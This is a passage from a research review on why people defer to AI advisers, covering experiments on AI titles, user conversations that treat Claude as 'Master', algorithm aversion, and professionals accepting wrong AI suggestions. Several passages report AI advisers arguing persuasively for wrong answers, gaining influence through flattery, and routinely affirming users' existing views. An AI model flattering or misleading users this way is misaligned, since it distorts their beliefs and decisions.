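In the first study, 309 people read about an AI home assistant, and those who placed it higher on a social ladder were more willing to use it. The other three studies were experiments. One showed 307 people a picture of an AI called Nina, described to some as a "task assistant" and to others as a "task manager". People rated the manager higher in rank (4.39 compared with 2.95 on a seven-point scale) and were slightly more willing to use it (5.46 compared with 5.14). They were also more willing to use a tutoring system when it was called a "teacher" rather than a "teaching assistant", by the same margin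 (5.54 compared with 5.22). In both cases, the higher title made the AI seem more human and therefore more competent.

The last experiment, with 308 people, concerned advice on improving a credit score, which people in a separate test had rated as the most critical of the tasks. Here the effect reversed. People found the "credit analyst" less humanlike and less competent than the "credit assistant", and were less willing to use it.

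Yanit suggests that when a lot is at stake and people know less than the machine, they feel vulnerable, look for an ally, and protect their own standing by thinking of a high-ranking AI as less human. This is plausible, but the questionnaires did not measure whether people felt their standing was threatened. There was also only one high-stakes task, and it differed from tutoring in more than its stakes. The two tasks were only about half a point apart on the seven-point scale of how critical they were.

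A title is a first-order cue, so on the prestige account it should matter most when people can't judge an adviser for themselves and a mistake would be serious. The reversal fits poorly with that prediction. It looks more like the resistance people show to dominant individuals, although calling a program an analyst doesn't give it the power to harm anyone. The titles changed people's willingness to use an AI they had seen only in a description or a picture. Nobody received any advice, so the experiments can't show whether a high-ranking AI would have had more influence over those who did use it.

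### Users who call the AI "Master"

Most people who use a chatbot at home have nobody telling them to follow it, so if they still submit to its judgement, workplace pressure is not the reason. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.

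To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI systems read the conversations. A small version of Claude first removed irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger version rated the rest on several four-level scales (none, mild, moderate and severe) and summarised what had happened, and software then grouped similar summaries. When the researchers compared the ratings with those of human judges, more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because Claude could rate a case "severe" that a human judge rated "moderate" and it would still count as agreement.

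One of the scales measured what Sharma and colleagues call authority projection, in which a user treats the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or final. In a mild case, the user tells the AI that it is the expert on some subject. In a moderate case, she regularly says that it knows better than she does, and in a severe case she submits to it completely. Severe cases appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, notably fewer than the roughly 1 in 300 that showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

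Deference itself may be much more common than this, because the scale picks up only people who put their submission into words. It would miss someone who defers to an AI by pasting its answer into an email without reading it.

The researchers then sorted 539 conversations by the role that the user had given the AI. From most to least common, the roles were:

| Role | What users did | Closest match |
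|---|---|---|
| Expert, mentor or adviser | Called it "Sensei" or "mentor" and asked for direction on work, relationships and life | Prestige |
| Subordinate | Made the AI call them "Master" | Neither: the user claims the higher rank |
| Owner or master | Called it "Master" and themselves its servant, and asked its permission | The language of dominance, mostly without the threat |
| Spiritual or divine being | Addressed it as "goddess" or "Lord" | Neither, though close to an extreme form of prestige |
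| Parent or partner | Called it "Daddy", "Mommy" or "husband" | Neither: attachment |

The most common role is the one we would expect from the prestige account. But a user can call an AI her mentor because it has given her good advice, because it sounds wise, or because everyone she knows consults it. Only the last is prestige bias, and a single conversation rarely shows which reason applied.

The list includes subordinate AIs because of an error in the rating system. It was meant to find users who placed the AI above themselves, but it also flagged some who placed it below themselves.

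Users who called the AI their master were probably not yielding to dominance, since they could escape any threat by closing the window. Some asked the AI to punish them, which suggests they submitted willingly. The researchers found that some of these conversations were role-play, and some of the "masters" appeared only in code comments. The best case for real pressure is a user who has come to depend on the AI and dreads losing it. A dominant person can control others by threatening to withdraw a benefit, and some heavily dependent users were distressed about message limits and lost conversations. But the company sets the limits, and the study gives no sign that the AI used them as a threat.

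Among conversations that already had some potential to mislead users or take over their decisions, signs of actual harm were more common the more authority the user gave the AI. Some users, for instance, sent messages the AI had written for them and immediately regretted it. The study can't show that deference caused the harm, since people in difficulty may be more likely both to defer to the AI and to act rashly.

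Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations in which the user risked handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rated positively more often than average, which the researchers think could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Conversations in which the AI risked distorting the user's beliefs were also rated positively more often than average, but in those the AI was most often agreeing with what the user already thought. Because enjoying agreement is not deference, the ratings for handing over decisions are better evidence that some people defer to AI because they like to.

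### Telling free deference from pressured deference

The most direct test for pressure is to ask for a private estimate as well. The trainee first guessed £8,000 for the van, saw a suggestion of £11,000, and priced it at £10,000, which is a weight of advice of 0.67. Suppose an experimenter also asks her for a sealed estimate that nobody at the dealership will see, and pays her if it is close. If she writes £8,600, her private weight is only 0.2, and the other 0.47 was probably due to pressure. If she writes £10,000 again, she believes the figure.

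The experimenter could also find out where the pressure comes from by varying who can see her price. If she moves her price towards the system's only when the manager will see it, she is responding to the manager's power. If she does so when only the other salespeople will see it, she may be worried about looking foolish for ignoring something they respect, which is the kind of pressure Hanson describes.

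Another test is to let people opt out without penalty. An employer could lift the requirement for a randomly chosen half of its staff and compare how often each half accepts the AI's answers. An immediate fall among those released from the requirement would point to pressure. If their acceptance didn't change, pressure was probably not why they followed the AI, but habit and convenience would still be possible explanations, as they are for the sales staff in China. The employer's explanation for the change would also matter. Employees may take a requirement as a sign that the company has tested the system and found it good, so some could stop following it because they think the company has lost confidence in it.

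## Does trust in AI advice follow its accuracy?

If the manager stopped asking for explanations, the trainee would be free to follow the pricing system or ignore it. The prestige and tool accounts both predict that she would follow it more after good prices and less after bad ones, provided she found out what the vans sold for. They differ mainly over what happens when she doesn't find out. She might go on trusting the system because of its reputation, or she might judge each price by the reasons given for it. Psychologists studied how people respond to good and bad advice from machines long before chatbots existed, and their best-known results seem to contradict each other.

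### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a statistical formula make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters. Across five studies, 2,367 people bet on either the formula's forecasts or a person's. The forecasts were of how well business-school students had done in three studies, and of how many air passengers had left each US state in the other two. People who watched the formula saw it make 10 or 15 forecasts and learned how far off each one was. In the first study, confidence in the formula averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched only the formula. Watching a person make larger errors reduced confidence in the person in only one of the four studies that tested this.

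The formula wasn't very accurate in the student studies. In the first, it would have earned people an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts, so they mostly saw it miss. But the aversion also appeared in the air-passenger studies, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the formula's. And most people who were equally confident in the formula and the human bet on the human.

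The finding that trust drops further for a machine than for a person who makes worse mistakes fits poorly with the simplest version of the tool account, because someone choosing between two instruments should keep the more accurate one. It doesn't particularly support the prestige account either, which predicts that trust drops when a source visibly fails, but not that it drops further for the machine.

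*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to show the opposite, because people relied more on the same advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then saw the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound off. Those told that the advice came from an algorithm moved, on average, 45% of the way from their first guess toward it. Those told that it was the average guess of earlier participants moved 30%. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% and 21%) and romantic attraction (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

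The two papers' findings can be reconciled. Participants in the weight, song and attraction experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts also chose the formula more often than the human. So people may trust an algorithm a good deal at first and quickly lose that trust once they see it make errors. People also tend to overrate their own judgement, and the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of a stranger's.

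Later reviews suggest that the task matters as well. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not need a personal touch. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and found, for example, that people preferred AI for predicting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reviewed 440 results and found a slight average aversion to AI, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing fast, and often results from how researchers study it.

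### Advisers with good and bad records

In most of this research, the advice was a number or a short recommendation. Cameron Jones and colleagues studied conversations with chatbots in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again.

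The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, this was the right answer every time, half the time or never, which gave the adviser a good, mixed or bad record. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The main result in each of the four experiments is how often people switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation:

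| Experiment | Participants | Told the right answers? | Good record | Mixed record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. AI | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. AI, conversation | 420 students in all | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. AI, conversation | | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3. AI, bare hint | | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3. AI, bare hint | | No | 19% | – | 16% |
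| 4. AI | 263 adults in all | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Another participant | | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The last question also differed between experiments. In the first two, participants had been very unsure of their answer to it, with an average confidence of just over 20%. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered most confidently and correctly, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. In the fourth, participants were confident in their answer but wrong half the time.

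When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an adviser with a good record much more than one with a bad record (67% versus 21% in the third experiment). Cue learning predicts this, and the prestige account also predicts that people will follow results when they can see them.

But the 67% who followed the adviser with a good record were all making a mistake. It was a reasonable mistake, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a participant starts with no idea how accurate the AI is, so that any accuracy from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to her. After four right answers out of four, she should expect it to be right about 83% of the time. Her own confidence is a much poorer guide, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If her errors and the AI's are independent and the two of them disagree, the odds that the AI is right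 are

$$\frac{0.83 \times 0.45}{0.17 \times 0.55} \approx 4$$

to one, or about 80%. If the AI had been wrong four times out of four, the same calculation would give it a chance of about 14%. So a sensible person would have switched after a good record and refused after a bad one.

In the first experiment, people responded less sensibly to a bad record. They had just learned that the adviser was wrong four times in a row, and they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure people were. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. They seem to find it hard to use advice in reverse, as they did when Li and Steyvers reversed the AI's confidence.

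Many people followed an adviser they thought unreliable, and neither its record nor its reputation explains why. They may have found its arguments convincing, or lacked the confidence in their own answers to resist them. When people in the third experiment were sure of their answers, a bad record cut the adviser's success to 21%, which was no longer reliably above chance.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

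In the second experiment, people weren't told the right answers, and the adviser's record made almost no difference. The third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and the result without feedback was the same: 48% of people followed an AI that had been wrong every time, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

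People did notice some of the errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, among participants who disagreed with the AI and got no feedback, 81% switched to its answer when it argued for the right one, but only 48% did when it argued for the wrong one. They could often recognise a bad argument without concluding that the AI was a bad adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to decide that the AI couldn't be trusted. This fits the finding by Landes and colleagues that people judge moral advice one answer at a time, even from a chatbot that has just given them absurd suggestions.

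This weak form of vigilance worked only for people who already had some confidence. Across the four experiments, when people were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was almost no more persuasive arguing for the truth than arguing for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 percentage points, mostly because people who were confidently right were harder to persuade. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly more resistant, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not. People usually consult AI when they are unsure, and they were worst at telling true arguments from false ones in that state.

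How often people get feedback in ordinary use is harder to establish. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. An AI classifier judged that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. However, asking a chatbot whether it is sure only produces more text from the same source. The answers rarely helped users check elsewhere. While 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Some users must have checked without mentioning it in the chat, so the study can't show how often people found out that an answer was wrong.

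The prestige account predicts that an adviser's popularity matters most when people can't see results. Participants in the no-feedback experiments couldn't see results, but they also had no information about how others treated the adviser. The experiments therefore show that people keep following a bad adviser when they get no feedback, but not that they do so because of its prestige.

### Arguments, records and reputation

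The third experiment helps to separate the effect of the adviser's reputation from that of its arguments. Instead of a conversation, some participants saw only a hint, a single message from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer and gave no reasons. Conversations changed 42% of people's final answers, and hints changed 17%.

A good record helped the hints too. With feedback, it raised their success from 6% to 25%, compared with a rise from 21% to 67% for conversations. The second rise is much larger in percentage points, but Jones and colleagues compared odds, which is usual when the starting rates differ. A good record multiplied the odds of switching by about 7.6 in conversations and 5.2 for hints, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that people may learn how far to rely on the AI's answer, as they would with any cue, without developing a special trust through conversation.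 This favours the tool account but doesn't quite settle the question, because the record had a larger effect in conversations on a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence (37 points against 18), and that difference was barely statistically significant.

People relied heavily on the AI from the start and relied on it less only after seeing errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the AI proved accurate. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a reliable increase.

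There was little room for an increase, though, and the comparison was slightly unfair because the AI usually argued for the truth in those first conversations but only half the time in the last. When the researchers instead used first conversations in which the AI was also right half the time, they found that its success rate rose from 74% in the first conversations to 90% in the last. The evidence for this rise is borderline, so a good record may increase reliance a little.

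Any prestige that AI already has when people first meet it seems to explain only part of the high starting point. Among people in the third experiment who got feedback, a hint persuaded about 30% of those who disagreed with it on the first question, while a conversation persuaded 61% to 74%. If most people had been deferring to the AI because of its prestige, its bare answer should have worked nearly as well. The participants who saw hints read that the AI was "experimental", which may have lowered its prestige. Even so, much of the AI's influence in conversation seems to have come from its arguments, which were not necessarily good ones. For example, the AI was more successful when it flattered people.

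The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisers, who were other participants, not experts. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. The human advisers had to argue for an assigned answer, which differed from their own on about half of the questions. The comparison therefore can't show whether people would follow an AI over a respected person.

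The researchers didn't tell participants whether the adviser was human. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it, but about half of those with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI. In the last conversation, those who thought so followed the adviser 51% of the time, and the others 47%. The difference is small and could be due to chance, so believing that an adviser was an AI seems to have mattered little. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, by contrast, people clearly gave more weight to a bare number when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. A source's label may matter more when people have no arguments to judge. But people in the fourth experiment formed their own beliefs about the adviser, and something in its messages could have affected both those beliefs and their answers.

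The AI also benefited far more than human advisers from a good record. Its success rate in the last conversation was 90% with a good record and 55% with a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for the humans. Cue learning doesn't predict this difference, because the two kinds of adviser had equally good records. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its record as a better guide to its future performance. Alternatively, human advisers may have undermined their own records by making false statements, such as one adviser's claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Even when arguing for the right answer, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for the AI.

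Both explanations leave some room for prestige. In the theory, people grant prestige to those they believe are skilled, and a right answer with a bad explanation is poor evidence of skill. Participants rated the AI as more reliable when it had a good record, but did not do the same for humans. However, good judgement alone would also lead people to credit an adviser for being right and explaining why. Participants in these experiments could not see what others thought of the adviser, so none of the results is evidence of prestige bias.

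The pressure account gets little support because nobody could punish participants for disagreeing with the adviser. Nobody paid them to be accurate either, so some may have accepted answers to save effort. Five short conversations are also a poor test of how people respond to a chatbot they have used for months.

### Trusting an adviser without following it

People can also think highly of an AI's advice without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with real money in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

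| | ChatGPT | Another participant | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of adviser (out of 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Rationality of adviser (out of 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

People rated ChatGPT well above the human advisers, but the differences in donations could be due to chance. This may not mean that people trusted ChatGPT without relying on it. When advisers named an amount, ChatGPT and the humans recommended almost the same one, £36.70 and £35.90 on average. Donations could then differ only if one group followed the advice more closely, and average donations are an insensitive measure of that. ChatGPT also affirmed what people were already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people whose plans are affirmed have no reason to change them, however much they trust the adviser.

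The result is therefore weak evidence that people ignore AI advisers they trust. It is better evidence that a high rating doesn't show that an adviser influenced anyone, because people may rate an adviser highly for agreeing with them. The decision was also an unusual one to take advice on, because how much to give away depends mainly on a person's own values, and people may not think anyone else knows better.

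In a fact-checking study, trust in the AI did correlate with behaviour, including how much people relied on the evidence. For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and the two documents it was based on. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say the claim needed more research, and they used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Those who trusted the AI more were less likely to say they had based their decisions on the documents (a correlation of −0.29). One participant who used the documents explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

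We would expect this correlation if trust replaces checking, but checking could also lower trust. People rated their trust after the task, and those who had read the documents carefully had more chance to discover that half of the verdicts were wrong. The correlation is also modest, as trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the documents.

Warren and colleagues also report that participants who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more, with a correlation of 0.43 across all participants. But they report negative correlations within each of the three groups that made up the sample. Since the groups trusted the AI about equally, these figures are very hard to reconcile, and one set probably has the wrong sign. The finding about evidence doesn't depend on these correlations.

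### Losing trust and regaining it

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured people's trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 problems, to track changes that a single measurement at the end would miss. On each problem, people gave an answer, saw the AI's, and answered again. They then learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Some were laypeople answering school science questions, and others were doctors choosing a diagnosis based on a list of symptoms.

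Doctors' trust in the AI after one problem predicted whether they followed its advice on the next. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Losing trust made doctors less willing to accept any of the AI's answers, so they avoided some of its errors but also missed much of its help. They needed more than a general opinion of the AI to tell its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones.

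Srinivasan and Thomason had an AI give reasons why its answer might be wrong when the user's trust was high, and reasons in favour of its answer when trust was low. This reduced over-reliance and under-reliance by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause before answering reduced only over-reliance. For the AI to adapt to their trust, people had to report it after every problem, because the researchers could not predict it well from behaviour alone.

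There is less evidence on whether trust recovers after an error. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people's trust tended to be lower after longer runs of misleading explanations and higher after longer runs of correct ones. This suggests that trust can recover, but it doesn't show how many correct explanations it takes to make up for a misleading one.

The learning rule that Li and Steyvers used, without the AI's stated confidence, gives a rough idea of how trust falls and recovers. Suppose the trainee thinks the pricing system is right 90% of the time, and the learning rate for her trust, $\alpha_b$, is 0.5. One bad price lowers her estimate to about 85%. The next good price raises it by only about one percentage point, because she already expected a good price. She needs about seven good prices in a row to get back to 90%.

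This slow recovery of trust keeps her estimate accurate. A system that is right 90% of the time gives nine good prices for every bad one, so each bad price has to count for about as much as nine good ones. Slow recovery is therefore not a sign that people judge AI unfairly. To show unfairness, an experiment would have to find that trust settles below the system's true accuracy, or that people trust a machine less than a person with the same record.

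The calculation also assumes that the trainee keeps seeing the system's prices. If she stops opening it after one bad week, she won't see the good prices that would have restored her trust. Her estimate could then stay too low indefinitely, whereas if it were too high, she would tend to correct it as she kept using the system and finding errors. This may be why temporary compulsion worked for the sales staff in China.

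### When professionals follow wrong advice

Professionals should be better than most people at spotting a wrong answer in their own field. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, believing that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

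| Experience | Accuracy when suggestion was right | Accuracy when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not. As in the good-record groups in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a run of right answers came before the wrong ones. But every radiologist saw the same run, so the study can't show how much of the effect was due to the record. The system was also simulated, and 12 errors in 40 may be far more than a hospital would tolerate in a real one. Radiologists who worked with such a system for months and learned the outcomes might become more careful.

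Experience had a similar effect elsewhere in medicine. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong AI advice, and people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The review also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and the improvement was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

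All three accounts can explain why novices defer more. On the prestige account, novices know less, so they have more reason to look for someone who knows better. Checking an answer also takes them more effort, so accepting it is more convenient. And in a real hospital, a junior doctor has more to fear from overruling a system that her seniors approve of.

But more experience doesn't guarantee better use of AI. Logg and colleagues also gave algorithmic advice to national-security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals gave the advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate because the advice was good.

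## Do people defer to AI because others do?

In most experiments on AI advice, participants work alone with the adviser. The trainee at the dealership works among salespeople, and she could learn three things from them. She could learn a pricing trick that a salesman got from the AI system, pick up the habit of opening the system before she prices a van, or come to believe that its prices are good and so give them more weight. The prestige account is about the belief, since she could pick up the trick or the habit without thinking highly of the system.

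### Skills and words that come from AI

In a 2025 experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether people would keep using a strategy that a machine had found after the machine was gone. Participants made ten moves through a network of linked points, gaining or losing points on each link. A player who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten gains of 200, while one who accepted three early losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and earn up to 2,650. Only one of the 600 participants in all-human populations discovered this second strategy.

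The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were AI programs that had practised on a thousand networks. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one as a teacher, and watched replays of that player's moves. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

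About 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people then passed the strategy on through every generation. Players in the last generation of the mixed populations still scored about 229 points more per network than those in the all-human ones, although their teachers were people who had learned from other people. In each generation, 30% to 50% of players described the strategy in writing, so many understood what they were doing. The strategy died out in the other six mixed populations, even though everyone's chain of teachers led back to a machine.

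Success bias is enough to explain why people chose the machines. In a simulation of the same process, machines no longer made a difference when learners picked teachers at random. Most players in the later generations never watched a machine. The experiment is good evidence that an AI's discoveries can become common knowledge, but people can acquire that knowledge without deferring to AI.

People can pick up words with even less thought. Yakura and colleagues measured how often podcast speakers used words that ChatGPT favours. They estimated the expected use from other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In unscripted science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36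 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common.

Their experiment shows how this could happen without prestige. 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Saying "mug" brings no status, and people pick up words from each other in conversation to a similar degree. A podcaster may also have picked up "delve" from another podcaster. To show that prestige matters, researchers would have to expose people equally to a more respected and a less respected chatbot and find that they borrow more from the more respected one.

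The later history of "delve" fits poorly with the idea that people copy AI's words because it has prestige. Use of the word peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell below the expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 30% in business ones, after the press and social media had made it known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI had also changed its systems to use the word less. That could explain a return to normal, but less easily a fall below it, since other words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech. Some speakers probably didn't want to sound like a chatbot, but they may still have trusted its answers. For example, someone might delete "delve" from an email to hide that ChatGPT wrote the rest.

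### How the habit of using AI spreads

The most detailed evidence that AI use spreads between colleagues comes from Microsoft. In early 2026, its engineers gained access to Copilot CLI, a tool that writes and runs code from instructions typed into a command window. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) tracked who took it up in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. According to the technology site LeadDev, an engineer's odds of trying the tool were 216% higher if more than a quarter of her skip-level peers, the people who share her boss's boss, had used it. That would raise a 10% chance of trying it to about 26%. In a blog post that draws on the study, Henley reports that the odds were 54% higher when at least a quarter of the people who reviewed an engineer's code had recently used the tool, and that managers had an even bigger effect.

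Colleagues also share projects, training sessions and bosses, any of which could lead them to take up the same tool at about the same time. So these figures probably overstate how much one engineer's use caused another's. The effect of managers is ambiguous, because an engineer may copy her manager out of respect or to stay in favour. Other versions of GitHub Copilot had also been available to Microsoft's engineers for several years, so they were choosing a new way to use AI rather than deciding whether to use it at all.

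LeadDev also reports that colleagues had the most influence on whether engineers tried the tool, while continued use depended on how well it suited their work. The pattern was similar among the sales staff in China, except that they started because they were temporarily required to.

A habit can spread even if nobody holds any opinion of AI. The simulation in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* has two kinds of AI user. One kind asks for suggestions but does most of the work, and the other lets the AI produce nearly everything. Each simulated person $i$ compares herself with a randomly chosen person $k$ and adopts that person's habit with probability

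$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta (z_k - z_i)}}$$

where $z$ is a person's skill and $\delta$ sets how strongly people respond to a difference in skill. Letting the AI do nearly everything gave better results at first, so when everyone could copy everyone else, that habit took over. But populations whose AI users did most of the work themselves were ahead after 18 generations, because their results varied more and gave the next generation better examples to learn from. These results depend on the assumption that heavy AI use raises average quality and reduces variety. If that is right, success bias can spread a habit that harms the group, with no help from prestige.

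Real users often have several reasons at once for following others. In interviews and focus groups for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors discussed an AI system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. One described a "herd effect", expecting to use the system less if many colleagues did not use it. Another said that colleagues' approval made the system more credible, which is close to prestige. A third said that using a widely accepted system could protect a doctor legally, which is a form of pressure. Doctors also passed on success stories, such as one about a collapsed lung that the system had spotted. A hospital could not distinguish these reasons by counting logins alone.

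Regret is another possible reason. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who could get help with a report from a senior analyst or an AI tool. Participants read which of the two their colleagues or manager usually consulted, which one they themselves had chosen, and that the client disliked the report. They reported more regret when they had gone against the usual practice. They also reported more regret when they had chosen the AI, but this difference was smaller if using AI was normal at the firm.

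On this explanation, people copy their colleagues because a mistake feels worse when they make it alone. They don't have to think their colleagues chose the better adviser. Whether the example came from colleagues or the manager made no significant difference, although a manager has more power to punish. But participants only imagined a choice that the researchers had made for them, so the study shows how people expect to feel and doesn't show whom they would consult.

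### Experiments that reveal what others chose

Experiments can separate other people's influence from shared circumstances by randomly varying what participants are told about others' choices. In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), people solving mazes could pay for help from an imperfect algorithm. Learning how many others had adopted it affected their decisions more than learning how accurate it was. Participants who adopted it after hearing about others also performed better than those who adopted it with no information, so following other people's example doesn't have to be thoughtless.

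*Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (2024) comes closer to testing the prestige account, because everyone received the same information about accuracy. The 254 participants forecast a share price and chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or an algorithm's. All learned that the algorithm had come within 10% of the true price in six cases out of ten. Some also learned that few earlier participants had used it, while the rest learned that most had. In the first group, 52% chose the algorithm, compared with 65% in the second.

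The difference of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 points. The information participants received about other people was very weak evidence. It came from a pilot study of 29 people, whom the researchers had split by how much they liked engaging with technology. In the half that liked it more, 36% had used the algorithm, compared with 71% in the other half. The researchers could therefore truthfully present the same algorithm as popular or unpopular, depending on which half they told a participant about.

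Participants may still have had good reason to follow the majority. They knew how accurate the algorithm was but not how accurate they would be, and they could have inferred something about how hard the task was from other people's choices. The majority was also right, since the algorithm's forecasts were off by 8.6% on average, compared with 18.5% for people who relied on their own.

Neither experiment involved a chatbot. The share-price study took place two days before ChatGPT's release. Its algorithm was a single equation, which participants could accept or reject only once. The most important missing experiment would randomly vary how many other people seem to follow a chatbot, keep its answers and past record the same, and measure how much weight participants give its advice. For now, the claim that people defer to chatbots because others do rests mainly on studies of other algorithms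 and of people copying people.

Such an experiment should measure use, belief and weight of advice separately. If participants who hear that a chatbot is popular consult it on 60% of questions instead of 40%, but give its answers the same weight, only use has spread. If the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6 on questions where everyone has to read the chatbot's answer, deference has spread too. Participants should also see different kinds of behaviour, because watching colleagues open a chatbot is weaker evidence of its quality than watching them replace their own answers with the chatbot's.

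*TIP* (2023) offers a way to study how belief passes from person to person. In its experiment, 15 pairs of people searched for threats, each person working with one of two drones. After each session, they rated their trust in the drones from 0 to 1. They then shared these ratings, and each person updated their trust in the drone they had not just worked with. Because the ratings reflected the drones' actual performance, the experiment did not isolate the effect of a colleague's opinion. Researchers could do that by collecting several genuine ratings of the same drone and passing on one at random.

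### A model of unchecked use

Colleagues keep watching each other, so a small influence on one person could build up across an office. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks. On every task, a person can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and check its answer. The AI's answer may be correct (worth 1), partly correct (worth ½) or wrong (worth 0). Each person has a belief about how likely these outcomes are, $P_C$, $P_P$ and $P_W$, and her trust is the score that she expects from the AI, $\tau = P_C + \tfrac{1}{2}P_P$. The value of each option to her is

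$$U_{\text{alone}} = p - c_s \qquad U_{\text{accept}} = \tau - c_a$$

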